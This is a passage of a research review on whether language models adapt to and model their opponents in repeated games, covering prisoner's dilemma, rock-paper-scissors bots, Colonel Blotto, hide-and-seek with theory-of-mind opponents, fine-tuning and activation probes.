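Affonso separates "strict reciprocators", such as Claude Opus 4.6, from "grudge-holders", such as the Gemini 3 models, which forgive less. This distinction is weak because GPT-4.1 counts as a strict reciprocator although it forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro, and because the newest models played only one trial in each combination of game and opponent. The gap between models that return cooperation and models that hardly ever cooperate is much larger. Failing to adapt can mean constant defection as well as constant cooperation. GPT-5 Nano defects almost constantly, so it gives up the gains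 from cooperating with opponents such as tit-for-tat.

Affonso's result for Llama 3.3 70B conflicts with that of Pal and colleagues. In their experiment, the model cooperated 50 times out of 50 after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, less often than after a defection. Affonso showed it the full history, sampled its replies with more randomness and pooled ten different games, and any of these could explain the difference. A model's forgiveness is therefore hard to separate from the effects of the prompt and the game. Similarly, in *More at Stake* (2026), multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how much models cooperated, even though it leaves the best response unchanged. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models tested cooperated more when the prompt gave them a selfish persona than when it gave them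 a cooperative one.

A new version of a model can also behave very differently from the last. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and also found marked differences between models in forgiveness and exploitation. The same instruction to be "rational" pushed different models in opposite directions. From a model's choices in 5 to 10 scenarios, the researchers could predict about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones.

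### Reacting to a move and modelling a strategy

Tit-for-tat uses only its opponent's last move, so it adapts to the opponent without estimating how that opponent chooses. An agent that models its opponent makes that estimate, so it can respond differently to two opponents that have just made the same move.

The rules that Pal and colleagues recorded show how much the difference is worth. GPT-4o's replies amount to grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4's amount to a strategy called Forgiver, which defects only when the opponent has just defected against its cooperation. Against the five standard scripts for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, from always cooperate to win-stay lose-shift, the totals would be:

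| Rule | Total over five matches |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 120 |
| Forgiver | 125 |
| Grim trigger or tit-for-tat | 129 |
| Best response to each opponent | 156 |

The reactive rules never defect first, so they all earn only 30 of a possible 50 points against the opponent that always cooperates. They also miss the 2 extra points from defecting in the last round against each of the three opponents that retaliate. Forgiver loses a little more to the opponent that always defects, because it alternates between cooperating and defecting. The opponent then earns 5 and 1 points in turn, an average of 3 per round, which is the same as it would get from mutual cooperation.

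Reacting to an opponent can even move an agent away from the best response. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), older models, including Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, played opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability $\alpha$. The models cooperated more as $\alpha$ rose, which the paper treats as a minimum level of strategic behaviour. But these opponents ignored the agent's moves. With the usual payoffs, defecting earns an average of $5\alpha + (1-\alpha) = 1 + 4\alpha$ a round and cooperating earns $3\alpha$. The advantage of defecting is therefore $1 + \alpha$, which grows as the opponent becomes more cooperative. A tit-for-tat player would also cooperate more as $\alpha$ rose, while an agent that had recognised the opponent's rule would always defect.

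Researchers can't easily recover a strategy from ordinary matches either. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a classifier on simulated matches to recognise four strategies, then applied it to models playing one another. It labelled 46.5% of Llama 3.1 405B's play as win-stay lose-shift and 31.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's as always cooperating. But ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit three of the four strategies equally well, so the researchers gave each sequence of moves a label for every strategy it could fit. The resulting shares describe those matches but don't show how Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have treated a defector.

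Changing the opponent between rounds can show whether an agent uses the history of play, but not how it uses it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares matches against one opponent with matches in which the opponent keeps changing and the prompt includes no history of the new one. An agent that only has a general tendency to cooperate should play the same way in both conditions, while one that plays tit-for-tat or models its opponent should play differently. A difference between the conditions therefore doesn't distinguish tit-for-tat from opponent modeling.

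Two studies give better evidence that some models do more than react. Za and colleagues found that models seemed to cooperate more with copies of themselves, but cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own. Their cooperation depended on how they expected the other player to choose, which is a belief about its strategy. In one match in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a reasoning model moved towards defecting after concluding that its opponent always cooperated.

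### Why an agent's play may not change

An agent that keeps cooperating when it shouldn't may have missed something about the game. To check this, Huynh and colleagues interrupted pool games between copies of the same model and asked whether paying 2 every round and reaching the target had a higher average payoff than paying nothing and missing it. At a risk of 0.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna correctly chose paying nothing 97% of the time in the first half of the game, yet they paid an average of 20.1 units in the same games. They had clearly read the risk and could compare the plans. But the question set out both outcomes for them, so they may never have made the comparison when choosing a move. Finding out would require measuring what the agent expects when it chooses.

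Another possible explanation is that the agent values cooperation or fairness for its own sake. Researchers can test this by stating the agent's goal. In Huynh and colleagues' games, four of the five models paid into the pool when playing copies of themselves, even at zero risk, when paying helped nobody. The researchers then told the models that only their own final cash mattered, leaving the rest of the wording unchanged. Average payments at zero risk fell from 18.0 to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Much of these two models' apparent generosity came from how they interpreted a prompt that stated no goal.

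Both models still paid about 20 units at a risk of 0.1. Strong risk aversion could explain this, since an agent might prefer a guaranteed 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. Only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted to the risk, paying 7.7 units at a risk of 0.1 and 20.1 at 0.9.

Pal and colleagues saw a cruder effect in the prisoner's dilemma when they added the instruction "Maximize your own number of points": Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o almost always defected. The instruction overrode the models' tendency to cooperate but did not make them better adapted, because a player that always defects ignores its opponent just as one that always cooperates does. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) separates disposition from belief more directly by altering the model's internal activity, with one adjustment for the model's own altruism and another for the altruism it expects from others.

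The agent may also be following a strategy from its training data. Neutral names for the moves don't rule this out, because 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the textbook payoffs. A better test is to change the payoffs until the textbook rule becomes a poor choice. In one series, Pal and colleagues set mutual cooperation at 10 points each and raised the payoff for mutual defection from 0 towards 10, while a player that cooperated alone always got 0. When mutual defection gave each player 9 points, cooperating could gain a player 1 point or lose it 9. Claude Sonnet 4 still used Forgiver, as it had when mutual defection gave 0. GPT-5 cooperated less as the payoff for mutual defection rose, and ended close to always defecting. These results fit a rule retrieved from training data better for Claude Sonnet 4 than for GPT-5, although a fixed disposition would produce the same behavior. An unfamiliar game with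 no obvious fair split would better distinguish these two explanations. The pool game is not ideal for this, because an agent can find the fair share by dividing the target by the number of payments. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite kept paying exactly that share after Huynh and colleagues deleted the phrases that hinted at it.

Finally, an agent may have a good reason to keep cooperating, because its opponent might be playing grim trigger and an early defection could end cooperation for the rest of the match. This reason disappears in a last round that both players know about, where defection earns more whatever the opponent does. Pal and colleagues had their five models play one another in matches of exactly ten rounds. In every match, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, as an agent protecting future cooperation would. The other four models cooperated to the end.

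Affonso found a similar split among newer models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of its games in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of tenth rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people in such games. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation in itself, but concedes that it may just not apply backward induction (reasoning from the last round to the first). But the last round of a prisoner's dilemma takes only one step of reasoning, so a failure to look far ahead is not enough to explain cooperation there. Defecting in the last round also does not show that an agent has modelled its opponent, because it is the best move against any opponent.

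Forgiving a defection can also be a reasoned choice when players sometimes defect by accident. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents with a neutral persona returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time without communication and 22% of the time when they could exchange messages. Players who can send messages can explain that a defection was a mistake, which a record of moves can't show. An agent that refuses to forgive may therefore be reacting sensibly to the little it knows. Rock-paper-scissors avoids this complication because it has no cooperation to restore or protect.

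## Zero-sum games against predictable opponents

The strongest evidence that some agents learn from an opponent's actions is a study Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, which compared four models with people in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Random play wins a third of the rounds, so a player that wins clearly more over a long match must be using a pattern in its opponent's moves.

### Seven bots with fixed rules

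The psychologists Brockbank and Vul collected the human data by having 411 people each play up to 300 rounds against one of 15 scripted opponents, or bots. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the openly available GPT OSS 120B each play 20 matches of 300 rounds against every bot, for a total of 90,000 moves per model.

Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule in 90% of rounds. Most of these rules choose the bot's next move by shifting from its last one. A shift up means playing the move that beats the last one (rock to paper, paper to scissors, scissors to rock), and a shift down means playing the move that loses to it. An oracle given the rule wins about nine rounds in ten.

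*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) gives exact win rates for people. Wang and colleagues show the models' results as graphs, so the table describes those results in words.

| What the bot's next move depends on | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier move, its own or the player's (four bots) | 57.9% to 66.5% | Higher than people | Above chance |
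| Its last move and whether it won, lost or tied (two bots) | 41.3% and 39.7% | Clearly higher than people | Near chance |
| Its last move, its last shift and the last outcome (one bot) | 34.1% | Near chance | Near chance |

The bots in the second row are much harder than those in the first because no single counter works against them. One of them repeats its move after a win, shifts up after a loss and shifts down after a tie. If an agent notices a run of upward shifts and counters them every round, each win makes the bot shift up again, so the agent keeps winning. Eventually the bot departs from its rule and wins a round. It then repeats its move, which beats the agent's counter again, and the agent keeps losing until the next departure. Over a long match the agent wins only a third of the rounds, and countering any other single shift does no better. To win more often, the agent has to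 notice that the bot's shift depends on the outcome of the previous round.

The three stronger models also reached a nearly optimal win rate sooner than people did, although people who kept playing ended up at a similar level. Part of this advantage may come from memory, because the models' prompt repeated the whole history before every move, while people saw only the result of each round as it happened. However, people were told that the bot's strategy was fixed, and the models were not. GPT OSS 120B also saw the full history, but its win rate fell as the match went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not make sense of such a long record.

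### Short programs that imitate each player

Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find out how players learn, which a win rate doesn't show. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to edit a computer program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. The starting program gave each move a probability of one third, and Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed the edits. After each edit, the system adjusted up to ten numbers in the program to fit one player's recorded choices, with all the people counted as a single player.

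It then scored the program on how simple its code was and how much probability it gave to moves in matches it had not been fitted to. For each player, Wang and colleagues picked the simplest program whose prediction score was within 0.005 of the best, then checked it on matches they had kept out of the search.

On this scale, pure guessing scores 0.333. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, an article about the study, lists how well each program predicted Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model's own program and the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 0.507, and the one for GPT-5.1 scored 0.506. The program for people scored 0.476, and the one for GPT OSS 120B scored 0.403. The three stronger models therefore seem to play similarly to each other and somewhat differently from people.

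Every program combines a record of which moves have paid off with a model of the opponent. In the programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B, that model is three numbers, for how often the opponent plays each move. The Gemini programs keep nine, for how often each move follows each possible previous move, and GPT-5.1's keeps 27, for how often each move follows each possible pair of previous moves. Against a bot that always shifts up, the three-number count is useless because rock, paper and scissors come up equally often, but the nine-number table shows the pattern within a few rounds.

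Yet people beat bots like this one about 60% of the time. Their program can do this because its payoff record keeps a separate value for each move after each combination of moves in the previous round. It can learn that scissors tends to win after the bot has played rock, without predicting that the bot will play paper. It learns slowly because each round updates only the value of the move the player made. The programs for the stronger models also update the values of the moves the player did not make, since the opponent's move shows what those would have earned.

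Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger models' higher win rates to their larger opponent models, but the programs don't establish this. The opponent tables contain only the opponent's own moves, while the two bots against which these models most clearly outdid people choose their shift by the outcome of the last round. The payoff record does include outcomes, so the extra updating could explain the gain just as well. A program can also predict a player's choices without working the way the player does, so Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses.

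### Bots that learn from the player

The other eight bots adapt by looking for patterns in the player's moves and playing whatever beats the move they predict. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes one of the simplest, which counts how often the player has stayed, shifted up and shifted down. If the player's last move was rock and upward shifts are the most frequent, the bot predicts paper and plays scissors. A player who keeps the same count can anticipate this and play rock, which adds one to the count for staying. The player has to keep counting because the bot will start to predict any shift the player uses often enough.

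Game theorists describe this kind of reasoning by levels. A level-0 player doesn't think about its opponent. A level-1 player plays the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player plays the best response to a level-1 opponent, and so on. The adaptive bots are level-1 players, since they predict their opponent's habits without considering that the opponent may be predicting them. An agent needs level-2 reasoning to beat them reliably.

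All five programs that Wang and colleagues selected are also level 1. They predict the opponent's moves from its past ones, as if the opponent were not watching them. This fits the results against the eight adaptive bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 did better than people against all eight, but every player won less often than against the fixed bots. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of the rounds, so the bots were exploiting them. The three stronger models were not exploited, but they won only slightly more than a third.

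The models may still be able to reason at level 2 despite these results. The most complex adaptive bot keeps 27 counts of the player's habits, and an agent that understood the bot perfectly could still lose track of them. Each program also had to fit one player's matches against all 15 bots, and the search favoured short code, so a method that a model used only against a few adaptive bots might not appear in the program.

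A newer experiment suggests that at least one model can do better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, a DeepSeek chat model and 172 people played rock-paper-scissors for 40 rounds against bots that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. A win added 1 point and a loss subtracted 1. With each extra level, the average score per round fell by 0.032 points for people and 0.233 for DeepSeek, but rose by 0.057 for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level, but it had an advantage because its prompt listed the last ten rounds, which people had to remember.

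Sohail and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the choices and estimated from it that GPT-5 usually reasoned exactly one level above its opponent. This evidence is weaker because the analysis left out the 45% of rounds in which the model gave no clear answer, and players who chose the right level more often did not score reliably higher.

Language models can also write the missing step as code. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) includes a rock-paper-scissors program written by a model. The program works out which move the opponent will predict, then counters the opponent's likely reply to that move. It had the best average result against the paper's pool of opponents. A program keeps exact counts over hundreds of rounds, while a model reading a long history may miscount.

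An agent that can't outplay an adaptive bot can still avoid losing to it by being unpredictable. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a model given a prompt designed to make its choices properly random played ten strong pattern-seeking bots, and its average score was close to zero. The model was playing safely rather than adapting, because the bots had access to the full history of play and it had access to none.

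### Static players in a game with nothing to exploit

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (June 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion, that a model's level of reasoning depends on the type of game and stays the same whatever happens. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in two games.

In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If a level-0 player picks 50, a level-1 player picks two-thirds of that, 33.3, and a level-2 player picks 22.2. In the original experiments, people averaged 36.7. Larger Qwen models mostly guessed lower, which Teo interprets as deeper reasoning, but the largest always answered about 44.4. That is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so it could be two steps of reasoning that start from 100 instead of 50. The players guess only once,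 so this game can't show whether a model learns.

The other game lasts ten rounds. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot, which pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token put in. People start by giving about half their tokens and then give roughly 0.9 tokens less each round. On average, the Qwen models' contributions rose slightly at every size. The 32-billion-parameter model almost always kept contributing, even when the prompt marked the final round.

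This is evidence of rigid play, but only weak evidence about opponent modelling. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes, so in any single round it earns most by giving nothing, whatever the others do, and there is no pattern in their play to exploit. The agents also played in groups of the same model, and if the whole group contributes steadily, even an agent that copies the others will appear not to react. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others would give on average, it gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token they would give. Teo accepts that larger models may behave differently, since Affonso found frontier models that defect in the last round.

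### Strong models against weak ones

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, had models play each other in a game based on an old Chinese story about a horse race. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and races each of them once. The faster horse earns a point, a tie splits it, and the higher total wins the tournament. The equilibrium strategy is to pick at random from the remaining horses. But if an opponent always races its horses from fastest to slowest, the agent can easily win by racing its slowest horse first and then the others from fastest to slowest. It loses the first race and wins the other six.

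Language models are poor at choosing randomly, so before each race Yang's software offered the model a randomly chosen horse. The model could take that horse or pick its own, which separated its decision to randomise from its ability to do so. Doubao 1.5 Pro, one of the two weaker models, kept to habits such as racing its fastest horse early, even when the prompt stated the equilibrium. The stronger models were GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without its reasoning mode. With the equilibrium in the prompt, they often took the random horse when they played each other. Against the weaker models, they picked their own horses and won more.

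The change in play between opponents suggests adaptation, and Yang interprets it as exploitation of the weaker models' habits. But each pair played only ten tournaments, and Yang did not calculate how much of the possible gain the stronger models achieved.

### Opponents that nobody has seen

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) tested a game in which players have no past moves to learn from. In this version of Colonel Blotto, a player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Each entry is one division of the trips, fixed in advance, and plays one match against every other entry. One tournament had 205 human entries, another added one entry from each of several models, and a third had 207 human and 207 model entries.

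People took all top ten places in every tournament. In the third, they won an average of 4.63 states per match, while the models won 4.37. Models divided their trips almost evenly, about 11 to each state, in 27% of their entries; people did so in 7% of theirs.

However, the models differed widely. In the third tournament, the nine entries from Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 points, those from Grok 4 averaged 290.5 and those from GPT-5 about 277. Every match awards exactly one point, so the human average must have been about 238. The best models therefore beat the typical person, though not the best people, while the weaker models lowered the models' average.

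People could send a different entry to each tournament, but they changed very little when models joined. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people reasoned from the rules of the game rather than from who their opponents were. They may have lost little by keeping similar entries. An entry that gives up one state and spreads its trips over the other eight beats an even split by eight states to one, and the few human entries of this kind won 4.36 states a match in the first tournament and 5.62 in the third. But a match won by eight states to one counts no more than one won by five to four, and the most popular human pattern, with five strong states and four weak ones, still did best in points. The small change in people's entries is therefore poor evidence that they can't adapt. The tournament also can't show whether models learn from actions, because the models had no actions to learn from.

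### Model strength and the complexity of the pattern

The five studies gave their agents very different chances to adapt:

| Study | Models | Opponent and length of play | Did play adapt to the opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.1, GPT OSS 120B | One bot for 300 rounds | Yes for the three strongest, except against the most complex fixed bot |
| Sohail and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek | One bot for 40 rounds | Yes for GPT-5 at all three levels |
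| Yang | Five models from 2025 | Another model for ten tournaments of seven races | Apparently, for the three strongest |
| Teo | Qwen 2.5, up to 32 billion parameters | Copies of the same model, for one guess or ten rounds | Not over the rounds |
| Dagaev and colleagues | 26 models | Hundreds of unseen entries, one match each | No history to learn from |

Against predictable opponents, stronger models mostly did better. Cross and colleagues ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024, against the same seven fixed bots. When it simply chose its moves, it did no better than chance against six of them. A model can be too weak to exploit even a simple pattern. The early Llama models, for example, failed to beat an opponent that always played Rock.

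Which patterns are simple also depends on the player. Cross and colleagues built an agent around GPT-4o that proposed explanations of its opponent's play and tested them against the opponent's moves. It won 74% to 77% of rounds against simple bots, but did worse than chance against a bot that copied the agent's last move. People beat that bot easily, and the same agent built around Llama 3 did well against it.

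The strongest models are limited by the complexity of the opponent's pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 came close to the oracle against simple bots but did no better than chance against the most complex fixed bot. Finding the rule is only part of the difficulty with complex bots. When Cross and colleagues gave their GPT-4o agent each bot's true rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the bots but still struggled with the seventh, whose rule took 352 words and nine cases to state.

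GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and the Gemini models in the rock-paper-scissors studies all reasoned before each move, so the effect of a model's strength is hard to separate from the effect of that reasoning. But Yang's stronger group included GPT-4.1 and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which used a separate reasoning mode, so this mode may not be necessary against a simple opponent, such as one that races its fastest horses first.

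## Tests that separate predicting an opponent from responding to it

An agent can lose to a predictable opponent because it has a wrong belief about something it can't see, such as the opponent's rule, because it mispredicts the next move, or because it chooses a poor reply. Its payoff doesn't show which of these steps failed. Researchers can find out by measuring each step separately. They can also give the agent the correct result of one step and check whether it then gets the later steps right.

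### Literal and functional theory of mind

Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to infer what others believe and intend. When Riemer and colleagues tested language models in 2024, they distinguished literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another player's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to that behaviour. Most existing tests measured only the literal kind, for example by asking what a character in a story believes. Such tests may be enough for people, who usually act on their predictions, but Riemer and colleagues argue against assuming that language models do the same. A later survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), connects the distinction to a "knowing-doing gap".

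To measure both abilities, they asked each model for its own move and, in a separate prompt, for a prediction of the opponent's. They then calculated the regret of an imaginary player that always played the best response to the model's predictions. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats one move, a wrong prediction leads this player to a tie or a loss, which costs 1 or 2 points compared with a win. If the two errors are equally common and a fraction $a$ of the predictions is correct, its regret per round is

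$$1.5\,(1-a).$$

| Model and prompt | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, with its prediction in the prompt | 92.0% | 0.119 | 0.643 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, reasoning before each answer | 33.5% | 0.998 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

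The first two rows show the gap that prompted the distinction. In the third row, Mixtral had its own prediction available when it chose a move and still lost far more than that prediction justified, so the failure came after the prediction.

Riemer and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test, in which they told Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move. The model's regret was 0.238, compared with 0.083 for a simple learning algorithm that started with no information. Instructing the model to maximise its reward reduced its regret to 0.153. Removing the payoff table reduced it further, to 0.103, but removing the history instead raised it to 1.275, worse than random play. The model seems to have relied on which moves had succeeded before, and to have been poor at working out the winning move from the payoffs.

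The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. The small DeepSeek-R1 model played almost perfectly, although its predictions were wrong more than a third of the time. It may have repeated whatever had won without predicting anything, or the prediction question may have prompted different reasoning than the request for a move did. But against an opponent that reacted to its moves, as tit-for-tat does, its regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.906 and its predictions were barely better than chance.

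### Better play without better predictions

If models fail to use their predictions, asking for a prediction before each move should help. Sohail and colleagues tried this in the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The agent played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to its choices. Prompting for predictions raised GPT-4.1's payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, DeepSeek's from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. GPT-5 scored 26.6 without this prompt, and neither it nor the prompted GPT-4.1 differed significantly from people.

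But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, so accurate predictions can't explain why those two models earned more. Across the eight groups of models and people, those that changed their choice more often earned more. The prompt may have helped simply by making the models' choices less repetitive, and so harder for the employer program to exploit.

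### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

In a study published in October 2026, Xie and colleagues built a game that let them check beliefs as well as predictions. Each player picks one of two actions. The seeker gains a point if the actions match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. In each main condition of live play, a model played 20 matches of 50 rounds without being told what kind of opponent it faced.

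Three of the six scripted opponents learn by estimating what the agent will do. ToM0 tracks how often the agent picks each action. ToM1 allows for an agent that is itself learning in this way, and ToM2 reasons one level further. Because these opponents are programs, the researchers could record two hidden numbers before every round:

- $b_t$ is the opponent's belief, meaning the probability it gives to the agent choosing action 1.
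- $q_t$ is the probability that the opponent itself will choose action 1.

The other three opponents were a biased random player, a player that learns which actions pay and a win-stay lose-shift player.

Larger models did not do better in live play against ToM2. Random choices would average 0 points a match, but Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters averaged −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, and the 72-billion version averaged −13.0 and −16.1, so ToM2 was exploiting both. Yet the larger version scored 48 out of 50 in every match against win-stay lose-shift in one role. Giving GPT-OSS-20B more room to reason made no consistent difference.

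The researchers also used a structured prompt to make agents state the opponent's strategy, its next action and the best response before acting. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points a match as hider against ToM2 (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1). As seeker it gained 1.7, which could be chance. With the same kind of prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider against win-stay lose-shift, although the runs compared also differed in other ways.

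The structured answers show that a small model can make a prediction and then choose the wrong response to it. Qwen2.5-7B always played the action it had just named as best. But as the seeker, it named the correct response to its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, compared with 959 of 1,000 as the hider. In a small test, GPT-5.4 chose an action that suited its prediction in all 54 decisions under each of three prompts, so its mistakes must have come from the predictions themselves.

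### What GPT-5.4 could infer and what it could use

To test forecasts alone, Xie and colleagues gave models recorded ten-round matches, so a model's choices could not change what it saw next. They scored each forecast by its squared distance from $q_t$. The square root of the average score gives a typical error in percentage points.

GPT-5.4 saw 24 of these matches without being told the opponent's type or rule. Its typical error was 25 points when it gave only a forecast and 24 when it also had to report the opponent's belief, a difference well within the range of chance. This result didn't confirm an earlier six-match trial, in which spelling out the beliefs had seemed to help. The reported beliefs were poor, with a typical error of 16 points, compared with 11 for answering "50%" every time.

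The history contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. A separate predictor that saw the same moves had a typical error of 14 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers had trained that predictor on other matches against the same kinds of opponent, which gave it knowledge that GPT-5.4 lacked.

They then replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of the opponent's belief with the true value. The model chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) with its own estimate and in 52 of 54 (96.3%) with the true one. Its typical forecast error fell from 21 points to 12. To check that the content of the belief mattered, and not just having a number, they also supplied beliefs taken from other matches. True beliefs cut the expected loss by 0.30 points per decision compared with those (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.39).

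This is a causal test, but an easy one for the model. A hider avoids the action it expects from the seeker, and a seeker copies the action it expects from the hider. In both roles, then, the agent's best choice is the action its opponent considers less likely, and GPT-5.4 only needed to choose that action once it had the correct belief. The result shows that the model's weakness was in inferring the belief from the moves, but it gives little evidence of how well the model would use more complicated information. The sample is also very small, since the 54 decisions came from six matches, one for each combination of role and learning opponent.

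GPT-5.4's forecasts were much better when it could read the opponent's exact update rules. When it worked through a match one round at a time and carried forward its own calculations, it came within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 rounds, compared with 43 of 54 when it had to work from the whole history at once. So its forecasts from moves alone were not poor because it couldn't do the arithmetic.

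### What fine-tuning changed

Xie and colleagues also tried to fix these steps by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, which means training the existing model further on new examples. They trained one version on the correct moves in recorded matches. Against ToM2, this version's average score rose by 15.8 points a match as seeker, to +2.3, and by 13.2 points as hider, to −1.2. Against GPT-5.4, which was not among its training opponents, it scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider.

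Training on moves did not make the model's predictions accurate. On six recorded matches, a version trained to give the whole structured answer still forecast the opponent's action much less accurately than a constant forecast of 50% would have. An agent can play well with badly wrong probabilities because the best response depends only on which side of 50% the true probability lies. For example, a forecast of 99% leads to the same action as one of 51%.

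Another version learned to state the opponent's action probability directly. With the opponent's type and settings in the prompt, its typical error fell from 28 points to 10 on matches it had not seen in training. In a new set of matches, the error was 11 points with those details and 23 with only the moves, so most of what the model had learned depended on being told which opponent it faced.

Leaving the details out of half the training examples reduced the typical error to 18 points, compared with 22 for a version that always had the details in training. Both were tested on the same new set of 60 matches, again with only the moves available. Forecasts improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse for ToM0. Nobody has yet tested whether the better forecasts lead to better live play.

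Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples, produced equally uneven results. After 600 updates, Qwen2.5-7B averaged +38.3 as seeker against win-stay lose-shift, about 0 against ToM2 and −8.6 against GPT-5.4. The researchers had no matching score from before this training, so they can't say how much of the result the training caused. In another run, training made the model's prediction, best response and final action agree more than 99% of the time, but its probability forecasts were worse than always forecasting 50%.

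Most of the live results come from 20 matches per condition, and the researchers trained each version only once. A second training run could give different numbers.

### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

All these tests rely on what a model writes when asked about its opponent. A wrong answer might mean that the model has not worked out the opponent's behaviour, or that it has but reports it badly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (May 2026) separates these possibilities by looking inside three openly available models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

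As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, a linear probe calculates

$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{c},$$

where training sets the numbers in $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers read the activations just before each model chose its move. They trained the probes on some games and tested them on others, so a probe could not succeed by memorising the answers.

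The researchers used probes to try to recover five hidden facts. In games with two actions, these were the opponent's probability of playing each action and the equilibrium. In a simplified poker game, it was an opponent's card. In The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word, they were that player's identity and the word itself. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for every fact except the secret word, for which the researchers used a different, cruder kind of probe. They call the distance between the true facts and a model's beliefs the observation-belief gap. The gap is smaller when beliefs are measured with probes than when they are taken from the model's written answers.

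A probe may also do some of the inference itself. To check this for Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the raw record of the game. It was no better than chance at finding the equilibrium, so the model must have done that inference. But it was nearly as accurate as the probe at predicting the opponent's action probabilities. Those probabilities are nearly the same as the frequencies of past moves, so decoding them doesn't show that the model had inferred anything sophisticated about its opponent.

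More demanding inferences were harder to decode. The researchers told the models that an opponent was one of two types. Probes on the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time when the types differed only in how often they played A, but less than 65% of the time when each type had different habits in "red" and "blue" rounds. The opponent's first and latest moves were also easier to decode from the activations than those in the middle of the match.

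### From a decoded belief to a move

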